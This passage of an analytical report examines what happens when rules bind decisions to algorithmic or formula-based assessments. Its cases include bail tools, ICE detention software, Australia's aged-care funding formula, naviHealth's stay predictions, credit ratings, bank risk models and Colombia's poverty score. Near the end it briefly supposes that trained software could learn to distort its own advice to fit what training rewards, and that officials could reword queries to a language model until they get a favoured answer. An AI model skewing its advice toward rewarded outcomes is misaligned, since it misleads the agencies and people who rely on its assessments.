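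This is stronger evidence for binding commitments than the laboratory experiments, because it comes from professionals making real decisions with access to facts the algorithm lacked. In this city a mandate would have changed who went to jail more than how many did, because the tool recommended release in about 84 percent of cases and judges released 83 percent. It would be hard to bind most judges and exempt only the best ones, because good and bad judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a count of overrides can't tell them apart. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably whether an individual judge was good or bad.

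The judges in this study also had unusually little information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. A judge with time to learn something from the defendant might override the score more successfully.

A mandate would also have removed the evidence behind this estimate. The researchers could evaluate the algorithm's recommendations to detain only because judges had ignored more than half of them. People released against the tool's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested than people released in line with it, which suggests that the tool was identifying real risk.

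In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that public pressure made judges follow recommendations more often without making their decisions more accurate. Judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterward, but the rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. Judges can therefore use a score to justify severity as well as leniency, depending on which decision they expect to be blamed for.

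### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

In Allegheny County, a high score could send a report of child maltreatment straight to investigation, but screeners could override that recommendation with a supervisor's approval. After the county introduced the scoring tool, a technical fault made it display wrong scores for some reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether staff could tell when a score was wrong. Screeners had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was mistaken, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova call these decisions corrective overrides in the 2022 version of the study.

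This result is compatible with the results for bail judges because the two studies tested different abilities. When a software fault makes a score wrong, the score can conflict with what a screener has heard from the caller or knows about the family. A screener who predicts harm no better than the tool can still notice that a family with a long history of serious reports has a strangely low score. The bail judges had a tool that was working properly, so they could improve on it only by forecasting better than it did. Discretion may therefore be more useful for catching malfunctions than for improving ordinary predictions.

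The size of that protection depends on how often tools malfunction, which a single fault in one county can't show. The Allegheny result is evidence that overrides followed the tool's errors, but not that children were safer, because staff can reject a wrong score and still make the wrong decision about a child. The result does give agencies a practical reason to keep records of overrides. If staff often rejected scores for one type of case, engineers could use those records to find a faulty input, which they couldn't do if staff had to obey every score.

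### Officers whose habits changed the tool

Overrides can also make a tool worse. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a tool that scored migrants in the custody of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to help decide whom to detain or release. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022), which draws on records obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that the department intended to reduce detention by basing it on danger and risk of flight. Officers kept the final decision. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that they overrode nearly 22 percent of recommendations in the first year, and 7.6 percent after the agency changed the algorithm in 2014.

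The override rate can fall because the agency has changed the tool to match officers' decisions more closely, though a manager might take the lower figure as proof of a better tool. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 20 people in every hundred, and officers detain 15 of them, for an override rate of 15 percent. If the agency edits the tool to recommend detaining everyone, and officers still release the same five people, the override rate falls to 5 percent although nobody's treatment has changed.

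*The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million ICE cases, counted 19 versions of the algorithm between 2012 and 2016 and found that officers' dissent and the agency's edits each led to more of the other. National policy also changed the tool, and *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* attributes two large changes to it. In February 2015, under President Obama, the tool stopped recommending that people be allowed to leave on bond, a deposit like bail. In June 2017, under President Trump, it stopped recommending release for anyone, however low their risk. Koulish and Evans conclude that officers' punitive use of detention had defeated the original reform, and that nearly every migrant ended up detained without bond.

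In the 2017 change, the agency rewrote the tool's advice but left officers free to reject it. Hausman, in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025), compared decisions before and after the new version took effect on June 5, 2017. The tool could now recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, and it recommended detention in more than nine cases in ten. Releases fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now recommended detaining people it would previously have recommended releasing. Supervisors also reinforced the tool's recommendations, because they became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

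The fall was steeper in New York. According to a court declaration published by the civil liberties group NYCLU (2020), the local ICE office released about 16 percent of people before the change and set a bond for another 13 percent. Over the next two years it released fewer than 2 percent and set a bond in 4 of 6,901 cases. This comparison covers whole years, so it includes the effects of other policies. Hausman estimates the software's effect better by focusing on the sudden break in June 2017.

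An ICE spokesman told Vice that officers still made the final decisions. Kentucky's judges also kept the final decision, and they overruled most of their tool's recommendations. The likely difference is that following Kentucky's default meant being more lenient than judges were used to being, while following ICE's new default meant doing what officers already did in most cases. Officers also lacked a judge's independence and answered to supervisors who backed the tool.

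None of these studies covers an agency that took away its staff's right to overrule a tool. The results for full compliance in Kentucky, Virginia and the bail court are projections that assume everyone else, including the people who fill in the forms, would have behaved as before. The tools were also fixed formulas that changed only when someone rewrote them. ICE's edits left a series of versions that outsiders could eventually examine, though the method first became public eight years after the launch, in *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020). Software that retrained itself on officers' decisions could have drifted toward detention in the same way without anyone at the agency deciding to change the policy.

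## Case reports of care decisions that staff could not or dared not overrule

Since 1 November 2025, when a new law on care for older people took effect in Australia, a formula has determined how much government-funded help a person can get at home, and the trained assessor who examined them can no longer overrule it. In the United States, staff at naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, could depart from a predicted length of stay, but former employees say that doing so put their jobs at risk. The evidence on both cases comes from internal papers, official inquiries, journalism and court filings, and it gives a clearer picture of the pressure on staff than of how many people received the wrong care.

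### From answers to a funding level

An older Australian who wants help at home first sees an assessor, who records answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. It includes 11 established clinical tests, of things such as mobility and memory, that the assessor can use as needed. According to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, the formula first works out what the person can do unaided, then assesses how well their present arrangements meet their needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their situation more complicated than that of similar people.

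For example, two women might both need help to shower, but one has a daughter who comes every morning. The formula could place them at different levels because the woman without a daughter's help has an unmet need. A person may be ineligible, qualify for a basic support scheme, or get one of eight levels of the Support at Home programme. According to EconoTimes, a separate algorithm gives Support at Home clients a priority category.

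An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision, but has little to decide because the Aged Care Rules prescribe the criteria for each level. The Rules set out the first two steps of the formula but not the equations for the compounding factors. In October 2025, a departmental official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but they could do so only if the department gave them the missing equations.

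### How the override disappeared

In a new manual issued on 31 October 2025, the day before the law took effect, the department told assessors not to use the override function to move someone between levels of ongoing home support. They could still override the formula to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. The department presented this as a clarification, but its list of expected questions included one that began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

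The department said that under section 81-10 of the Rules, nobody could recommend or approve an ongoing level other than the one the formula produced. It told assessment organisations that this reading rested on clear legal guidance, but it blacked out the legal advice when it released the papers, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The answer it had prepared for First Nations clients was that assessors could not override their results either, but should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

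The software still has an override button, which prompts the user for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and to raise departures from the guidance with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. ANAO reports that the department awarded $1.5 billion of these five-year contracts in December 2024. The papers describe a "supportive and educational approach" and mention no penalties, but an organisation that hopes for renewal has a reason to keep its override count low.

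The department had earlier advice to be cautious. It ran a three-month trial of the questionnaire from April 2023, collected 22,002 assessments, and hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would at first run alongside human funding decisions, and said it was prudent to test such systems before using them to determine anyone's funding. Its review did not cover whether the formula was good enough to replace a human decision maker.

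Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Assessors had used the depression scale and two incontinence scales with fewer than 3 percent (about 660) of the 22,002 participants, probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for them. The trial therefore provided limited evidence on how depression and incontinence affect the need for care. Few participants took the memory tests in the first half of the trial, and the department had to remind assessors to use them.

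Officials and critics disagree about whether the department tested the algorithm. Aged Care Guide reports that evidence at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators question officials, showed that nobody had trialled it before the launch. The department points to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed later changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Both accounts can be true, because collecting a lot of data with the questionnaire, as the department did, is different from testing the final formula under a law that forbids anyone to correct it.

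### The case for a formula that assessors cannot bend

The department makes a serious argument that funding is limited and that a standard formula shares it fairly by giving people with similar needs the same support. Suppose a region has 1,000 clients, moving up one level adds $8,000 a year, and assessors raise one client in ten by one level. That adds $800,000 a year, which would otherwise pay for 20 packages of $40,000. If the budget is fixed, people the assessor has never met go without. The extra money may also go to clients who argue well or have a generous assessor, rather than to those in greatest need.

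Aged Care Minister Sam Rae told Aged Care Insite that the new system was faster and fairer, and that qualified assessors had completed about 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026. Speed matters because about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days, according to ANAO.

The commitment to follow the formula ensures that the same answers produce the same funding, but assessors may still give different answers about the same person. The Council of Elders (2026), which advises the government on aged care, noted that inconsistent training was leading assessors to reach different results, and that assessors had limited access to clinical information. If one assessor records that a man can dress himself and another records that he needs help, the formula will set different funding for him depending on which assessment is used.

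A formula can also be consistently wrong. Aged Care Insite published a critique arguing that the errors of the 11 clinical tests compound when the tool combines them, and that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would. The first point is weakened by the fact that independent errors partly cancel. If each test were off by about one point in a random direction, their sum would typically be off by about 3.3 points, not 11. Errors that are all in the same direction don't cancel, and these would produce the suspected underfunding. According to the critique, no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare, so the underfunding has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

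### What the Ombudsman found and did not test

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the criticism was mainly about explanation and oversight. Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also not followed two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. One was for plain-language explanations, published algorithms and a way to seek review, and the other was for a body to audit automated decisions.

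The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether independent specialists would be able to use it to recalculate people's results. That is a sensible test, because a family that entered its own answers and got a different level from the one in its letter would know that something had gone wrong.

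The Ombudsman's report supports the claim that assessors cannot fix a bad result, but it does not show how common bad results are, because the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. The public petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes a person with a brain tumour who was on the third of four levels under the old system. After reassessment, the algorithm placed them on the third of eight, which the petition calls a fraction of their earlier support. If the account is accurate, the loss is serious, but one case cannot show how common such losses are, or whether the fault lay in the answers, the equations or the amount of money attached to each level.

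Review figures are the closest thing to a check on the results. A client or their registered supporter has 28 days after receiving a decision to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. Aged Care Guide reports that the department affirmed 92 decisions, varied or set aside 132, and found that 102 requests had no legal standing. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests. Of the 224 decisions the department affirmed or changed, it changed 59 percent.

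That percentage is not the tool's error rate, because it covers only people who applied, and those with strong cases are more likely to apply and persist. The listed outcomes add up to 541, very few compared with 250,000 assessments in half a year, though the two figures may cover different periods. An 85-year-old frail enough to need more help may also be too frail to write a submission within four weeks.

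The reviews may not test the formula. A reviewer has to apply the same Rules, and presumably can't award a higher level just because the result seems clinically wrong. The reviewer would have to find that the assessor recorded something incorrectly or left something out. If so, the 132 changed decisions are better evidence of errors in the answers than of flaws in the formula, and a person whose answers were all correct would have little to gain from a review.

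### Proposals to restore judgement

The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill to restore the override. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would let assessors change a result when their clinical judgement indicated it was inaccurate. Notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and people assessed since November 2025 could seek a reassessment. According to the petition, which is a campaigner's account and not a parliamentary record, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. Aged Care Insite separately reports a non-binding Senate motion on the assessment system.

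The Ombudsman recommended letting the delegate substitute a different decision if the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department noted this proposal without agreeing to it, and referred instead to a more limited way of escalating complicated cases. From January 2027, the government expects people in exceptional circumstances to have their own route to a review. Independent reviewers will also examine the algorithms that set funding levels and priority, and should report by the end of June 2027.

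These proposals differ mainly in who has to act first. Under the bill, an assessor who notices a problem could correct it during the assessment. Under a route reserved for exceptional cases, someone would have to argue that the case is exceptional, and the route's effect will depend on how strictly the department defines "exceptional". If the formula is slightly too low for thousands of people with dementia, none of them is exceptional, so the route would help few of them. It would better suit a person with a rare combination of conditions that hardly appeared in the trial data.

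### Where the pressure went

The Australian formula has no incentives of its own, but removing the override changed what the people around it could achieve by other means.

The first of these is the answers to the questionnaire. The department told assessors that they still played a critical role by using clinical judgement to complete it. An assessor who thinks a client deserves level 4 can no longer choose level 4, but can resolve a doubtful answer in the client's favour. None of the papers or inquiries described here documents Australian assessors doing this, although the next section describes officials who altered poverty scores around a cutoff. An assessor who gives fuller answers because they now matter more may also just be doing a better job. The department could not easily distinguish the two from its data, because both would appear as a rise in recorded need.

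An assessor who believes the formula has given someone too little help at home cannot raise the level, but can still recommend residential care. Some clients could end up in a nursing home because it is the only kind of extra support an assessor can recommend on their own judgement. This is an inference from the rules, not a documented pattern. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) warns that the programme's settings are often accelerating older people's decline, but attributes this to long waits, higher prices and co-payments as well as flaws in the tool.

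Control over the equations has also become more valuable, because a change to the weights now affects everyone, not only the cases where assessors chose to accept the new result. The department has promised to review the algorithm regularly and update it, which it should, but it also has to keep spending within a limit. A small cut to the weight on one compounding factor could lower thousands of awards without any assessor or delegate deciding to cut them. ICE's edits to its detention tool, described in the previous section, show that an agency can change policy this way. Nobody has shown that the Australian department has done so, and publishing the equations would make it much harder to do unnoticed.

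The department has also lost a record of refusals like those in Allegheny County, where staff tended to reject the faulty scores. If Australian assessors could record the level they would have chosen, even without the power to award it, the department could look for groups of clients whom assessors consistently placed higher than the formula did. Monitoring the formula's results can show that people with dementia receive an average of level 4, for example, but not that experienced clinicians would have given them level 5.

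### A prediction that staff had to match

No law forbids overrides in the American case. NaviHealth manages post-hospital care for Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance for older Americans. The government mostly pays these plans a fixed amount per member, so an insurer usually saves money when a patient leaves a nursing home sooner. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with records of earlier patients.

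In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT published an investigation of how insurers used the tool. They described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer was a naviHealth client, not UnitedHealth itself. The software predicted that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. The insurer stopped paying on the seventeenth day, when she still could not dress herself or use the toilet alone. More than a year later, a judge ruled that the insurer owed her for further weeks of treatment.

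Ross and Herman then reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told naviHealth's case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the predicted length. In 2023 they tightened the target to 1 percent. Staff who missed it risked discipline or dismissal. One former case manager, Amber Lynch, said the company had fired her for missing its targets.

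The target makes more sense as an average across patients, since 1 percent of a single 17-day stay is only about four hours. But an average can make one patient's complication a reason to send another home. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in all. A 3 percent margin allows about ten extra days in total, and a 1 percent margin allows about three and a half. If one patient develops an infection and needs another week, a case manager with the 1 percent margin has to shorten other patients' stays or miss the target.

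UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It said the prediction is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what support a patient may need. It also said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that physicians, not the software, make any decision to refuse coverage. Even if physicians have the formal authority, the prediction may still largely determine what they decide. If case managers are judged on matching the predicted date, they have a reason to prepare each case to fit that date, and a busy physician sees the cases they have prepared.

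This arrangement is harder to detect than Australia's, where anyone can read in the Rules that assessors may not change a level. A naviHealth patient could learn only that a doctor had reviewed the case, and the pressure on the case manager became public because employees spoke to reporters. A penalty for departing from a prediction also discourages the most useful departures, because the patients whose needs the software most underestimated need the longest extensions.

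### The lawsuit over who decided

In November 2023, families of patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, against his doctors' advice, and his family paid for his care until he died the following year.

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, based on the share of refusals that were reversed when patients appealed. This figure has the same weakness as the Australian review figures. The complaint says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, so 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. The reversals suggest that the insurer could not defend many of the refusals that patients challenged.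 Together with the low appeal rate, they also suggest a financial motive for bad refusals, since an insurer that loses nine appeals in ten still saves money if hardly anyone appeals.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court could examine whether the company kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's own standards for care. The judge also excused the families from first completing Medicare's appeals process. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

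*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a separate inquiry by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The increase fits the families' account, but it is weak evidence about nH Predict because the figures cover requests to approve care before it starts, while the lawsuit is mainly about when care ended. The company also changed other parts of its review process in the same years.

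The targets could also have made the software look more accurate than it was. Suppose it predicts 17 days for a patient who needs 24, the insurer stops paying on day 17, and the family takes the patient home because it can't afford to pay. The record then shows a 17-day stay, matching the prediction. If naviHealth used such records to make later predictions, the software would keep predicting about 17 days for similar patients. The public evidence doesn't establish whether the company did this. But even if it never changed the software, a manager comparing predicted stays with actual ones would have found close agreement, because staff were under orders to keep stays close to the predictions.

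## What happened to credit ratings, bank risk models and poverty scores once rules relied on them

Researchers can see what a binding rule does to an assessment only by comparing the same kind of assessment with and without the rule. The care cases in the previous section don't allow that comparison, but some older cases come close. Rules have tied consequences to credit ratings, banks' own estimates of default and a poverty score in Colombia, and for each there are records from before the rule or from cases it didn't cover. None of these assessments came from software that trained itself on the consequences, so any change had to come from what people did.

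### A rating that is also a permit

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, uses a scale from Aaa down to C, and investors call anything rated Baa or better investment grade. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) describes how US rules came to depend on these ratings. In 1936 the Treasury barred banks from buying bonds that rating manuals called speculative. In June 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, tied the amount of capital brokers need (owners' money that absorbs losses) to the ratings of the bonds they hold. It counted only ratings from agencies it recognised, which at first were Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The SEC recognised only four more agencies in the next 25 years, and mergers absorbed all four.

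A high rating from a recognised agency therefore gave a bond's owner information about its risk and permission to hold it with less capital. That permission is worth money even if the rating is uninformative. Behr and colleagues cite one sign of this from 2003, when the SEC recognised another agency, DBRS, and DBRS ratings began to have more effect on the interest borrowers paid.

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, by Opp, Opp and Harris, models an agency that sells ratings under such a rule. The agency decides how much research to do, and investors know how careful it is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 firms want to sell bonds and half of them are sound. Financing a sound firm creates $10,000 of value and financing an unsound one destroys $14,000, so investors won't buy an average bond. Checking a firm costs the agency $5,500, and firms pay the agency the full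 value of a high rating.

| Value of the permission, per bond | Agency's profit if it checks all the firms and rates only sound ones highly | Agency's profit if it rates every firm highly without checking |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$50,000 | Nobody would pay |
| $2,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| $4,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |

With no rule, research costs more than the sound firms would pay, so the agency does none. If the permission is worth $2,000, research becomes profitable, and the rule leads the agency to produce information that didn't exist before. At $4,000, the agency earns more by skipping the research and rating all 100 firms highly. Investors know that the average bond loses $2,000, but they buy it because the permission that comes with it is worth $4,000.

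Opp and colleagues proved in a model that a rule favouring highly rated bonds can make ratings more or less informative, but always increases the volume of highly rated bonds. If the rule favours these bonds strongly enough, rating agencies can no longer profit from researching what they rate. The model therefore gives a reason to tie consequences to an assessment, as long as the consequences are modest.

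Behr and colleagues compared firms with the same Moody's rating, some rated before the new 1975 rule and some between July 1975 and the end of 1978. Over the years to 1987, the firms rated after the rule were more likely to default. The published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, reports that firms first rated Baa after the rule were 19 percent more likely to fall to speculative grade. Borrowers now needed ratings whether or not they were accurate, so the agencies had an incentive to inflate them, and the standard a firm had to meet for each grade fell.

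Around the same time, the agencies stopped charging investors and began charging the borrowers they rated, which could also have made them lenient. But Moody's had switched in 1970, and the date of the SEC's rule fitted the data better than 1974, when Standard & Poor's switched. Both groups of firms went through the recession of 1981–82, and the result disappeared when the researchers tested other start years for the rule. They couldn't separate the effect of relying on ratings from the effect of keeping out new competitors, because the SEC did both at once.

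### Insurers that could choose who rated their bonds

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress tried to end this reliance through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. The SEC took ratings out of its 1975 rule at the end of 2013, and brokers can now use their own written procedures to judge whether a bond carries minimal risk. A bond no longer qualifies on its rating alone, but the firm now judging it is the one whose capital depends on the result. The act didn't cover state insurance regulators, who still set insurers' capital requirements largely by ratings.

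In 2021 the states tightened that link by replacing six broad bond categories with twenty. Until then, life insurers had to hold the same capital, 0.39 percent of a bond's value, for every bond rated from AAA to A−, so they had a reason to buy the riskiest bonds in that range. An AAA bond now requires 0.16 percent and an A− bond 1.02 percent. But insurers could still use private letter ratings, which only the paying party sees.

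*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the insurers hit hardest by the new capital charges moved furthest into privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. The share of life insurers' bonds with private ratings rose from about 5 percent at the end of 2020 to 10.4 percent at the end of 2024. When a company had both privately and publicly rated bonds in the same quarter, the privately rated ones carried a capital charge about 1.9 percentage points lower. The reform appeared to make the affected insurers' portfolios safer, but correcting for lenient private ratings removed about half of that improvement.

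Privately rated bonds also pay more interest than other bonds with the same rating. The extra interest could reflect hidden risk or compensate investors for owning something hard to sell. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) tested both explanations by counting later defaults and measuring how far heavy trading moved prices, and found that each was partly right. The extra defaults were equivalent to overstating the rating by one notch overall, such as A instead of A−, and by three notches among investment-grade bonds.

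These insurers paid for the ratings themselves. Earlier studies had found that agencies paid by investors were stricter than agencies paid by borrowers, and Behr and colleagues cite a finding that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, was as accurate after the SEC recognised it as before. An investor deciding what to buy wants an accurate rating, but also gains from a flattering one once its capital requirement depends on the rating.

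In this case, insurers changed who rated their securities. According to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, state regulators looked at 109 securities that switched from the regulators' own assessors to private ratings in 2023 and found that nearly all were rated higher, by 2.74 notches on average. According to CeFPro Connect, the regulators later withdrew their report, citing limited data and possible misinterpretation. But a Columbia University study described by Institutional Investor also found that bonds making this switch were upgraded more than four times as often as they were downgraded. Insurers presumably switch the bonds they expect to gain from, so these figures exaggerate how lenient private agencies are in general.

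Choosing the highest of several ratings can inflate the result even if every assessor is honest. If three unbiased assessors each typically err by about one notch, the highest of their ratings will be about 0.85 notches too high on average.

The rules did restrain insurers, however. Gschossmann and colleagues cite work by Becker and others showing that once regulators removed the capital requirement for mortgage-backed securities, insurers kept more of them after downgrades, especially if they were short of capital.

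### Banks that estimated their own risk

Since 2007, German banks have had two ways to calculate the capital they need for business loans. Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan of €100 requires €8 of capital for any firm without an agency rating, and few German firms have one. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year, using a model that it builds and supervisors approve. A formula from an international agreement called Basel II then turns that estimate into a capital requirement. The median estimate, 0.38 percent, requires €5.19 of capital, while an estimate of 0.54 percent would require €6.09.

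Only 45 banks, mostly large ones, adopted the model-based approach. They moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. They also reported default estimates for loans that had not yet moved, but those estimates did not affect capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared the two groups of loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*.

| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Predicted to default within a year | Actually defaulted |
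|---|---|---|
| The estimate did not affect capital | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| The estimate determined capital | 1.8% | 2.6% |

Risk estimates that determined how much capital banks had to hold were too low in every year, through a downturn and a recovery. Loans with these estimates might have gone to different kinds of borrowers than other loans, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for firms that had borrowed from several of these banks. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they determined capital. Banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk, although interest data existed for only a small part of the sample.

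Banks understated default risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. Under Basel II's formula, a small cut in estimated default risk reduces the capital requirement most for the safest borrowers. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06 percent would default, and 0.53 percent did. Banks with less capital reported lower estimates for the same firm than banks with more. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

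The banks had an incentive to lower their risk estimates, but they couldn't change an approved formula without permission, and they didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio switched. The problem was worse in new loans. Behn and colleagues suggest that staff may have left out unfavourable impressions that should have gone into the model, such as doubts about a firm's managers.

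They could not rule out a more innocent explanation, which is selection, as in the cooperation game described earlier. If several banks assess the same firm and the most optimistic one offers the best terms, that bank wins the loan and its estimate enters the records. The recorded estimates would then lean optimistic even if no bank deliberately understated the risk.

Another possible explanation, that rigid rules kept banks from correcting their models, is unlikely to be the main one. Banks using a more advanced version of the approach had more freedom, because they also estimated how much they would lose after a default, yet their loans had lower capital requirements and higher actual losses.

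Banks had to check their models against actual defaults every year, but the gap could last so long because defaults among safe borrowers are rare. If a portfolio contains 200 loans with a true default rate of 0.53 percent, and defaults are independent, the chance of no defaults in a given year is about 35 percent. In such a year, a supervisor looking only at that portfolio would see nothing wrong with an estimate nine times too low. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern because they had hundreds of thousands of loan records from all 45 banks.

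The models that determined capital were somewhat better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, even though they understated how many would. The banks that adopted them expanded their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks. Behn and colleagues don't judge whether the extra lending was worth the thinner safety margin. A 2017 revision of the Basel rules set stricter minimum values for the models' estimates and limited how far models can reduce a bank's capital requirement below the standard one.

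### Colombia's jump at 47

In the 1990s, Colombia began scoring families from 0, the poorest, to 100, based on their housing, utilities, schooling, income and household members. An urban family that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring program, but municipalities decided when to interview people and processed the answers.

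In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the poverty score formula to municipal officials. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified.

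The formula didn't change, and officials rarely overwrote the final score. When Camacho and Conover recalculated scores from the recorded answers, most matched the official scores, and the jump was still there. The false information was therefore in the answers. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31 and had identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97 percent of them scored below the cutoff, compared with about half the people in a national survey.

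Camacho and Conover focus on local politicians, who could offer insurance in return for votes, though families also had a reason to want a low score. Before officials knew the formula, many municipalities held more interviews around elections, when voters often believed that an interview was enough to qualify. Afterward, places with closer mayoral races had larger jumps, but only in the six months before an election, which is hard to explain if only families were lying.

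Camacho and Conover tested several other explanations for the jump. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the resulting scores did not bunch just below 47. A recession in 1999 made many families poorer, but Camacho and Conover found no jump in scores at the cutoff when they applied the formula to household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat. They also found no sign that interviewers had shifted toward poorer neighbourhoods.

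Some of the people whose scores fell may have needed the insurance. If so, the officials were correcting a formula that was too strict, as an Australian assessor might by resolving a doubtful answer in a client's favour. The study also doesn't show how mayors would have handed out insurance without a score. They might have favoured their supporters even more.

Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder for officials to aim at the cutoff, but it also prevents families from checking their own results, which was the Ombudsman's concern in Australia. The danger in Colombia came from giving the formula to the people who entered the answers. Separate staff could have entered or spot-checked the answers while the formula stayed public.

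### What carries over to AI systems

These cases are good evidence that people will reshape an assessment once a rule gives it consequences, but not that a trained system would do so by itself. Colombia's formula still gave the same scores for the same answers, and Basel II's still gave the same requirements for the same estimates. Whether software learns to distort its own advice depends on what its training rewards, and the training experiments described earlier are better evidence about that.

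A trained system could still pass on distortions that people had introduced. Suppose an agency trains software on records like Colombia's to predict who will need hospital care. Among 100 families with the same recorded answers, 70 answered truthfully and have a 60 percent chance of needing care. Officials altered the answers of the other 30, who are better off and have a 20 percent chance. The software would learn to predict 48 percent for all 100. Its predictions would look accurate against hospital records, but they would underestimate the needs of the families who told the truth. A fixed formula would at least have scored those families correctly.

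A vendor's interests could also shape the software, for example if the vendor keeps the versions that clients renew. If banks' capital requirements depended on a vendor's default estimates, banks would tend to buy the version with the lowest estimates. The best-selling version would then probably understate risk, even if engineers had trained every version honestly.

AI may make it much easier to shop for a favourable assessment. An insurer has to pay for each rating, but an official who dislikes a language model's answer can reword the question and ask again for almost nothing. If a rule binds the agency to the recorded answer and nobody records the earlier attempts, the official still has discretion over which answer to keep, but the record doesn't show it.

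None of these studies compares a binding assessment with one that officials could override, which limits what they can show about binding commitments. The German study compares estimates that the rules used with estimates they didn't, and the studies of ratings and poverty scores look at what happened after a rule was introduced or its formula became known. The closest comparison is between Colombia and Virginia. Virginia's judges were free to ignore the score, and researchers found no sign that officials had manipulated it. This contrast fits the idea that people tamper more with binding scores, but it could also arise because Virginia's probation officers didn't have to win elections.

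## Rules and procedures that keep the decision with people

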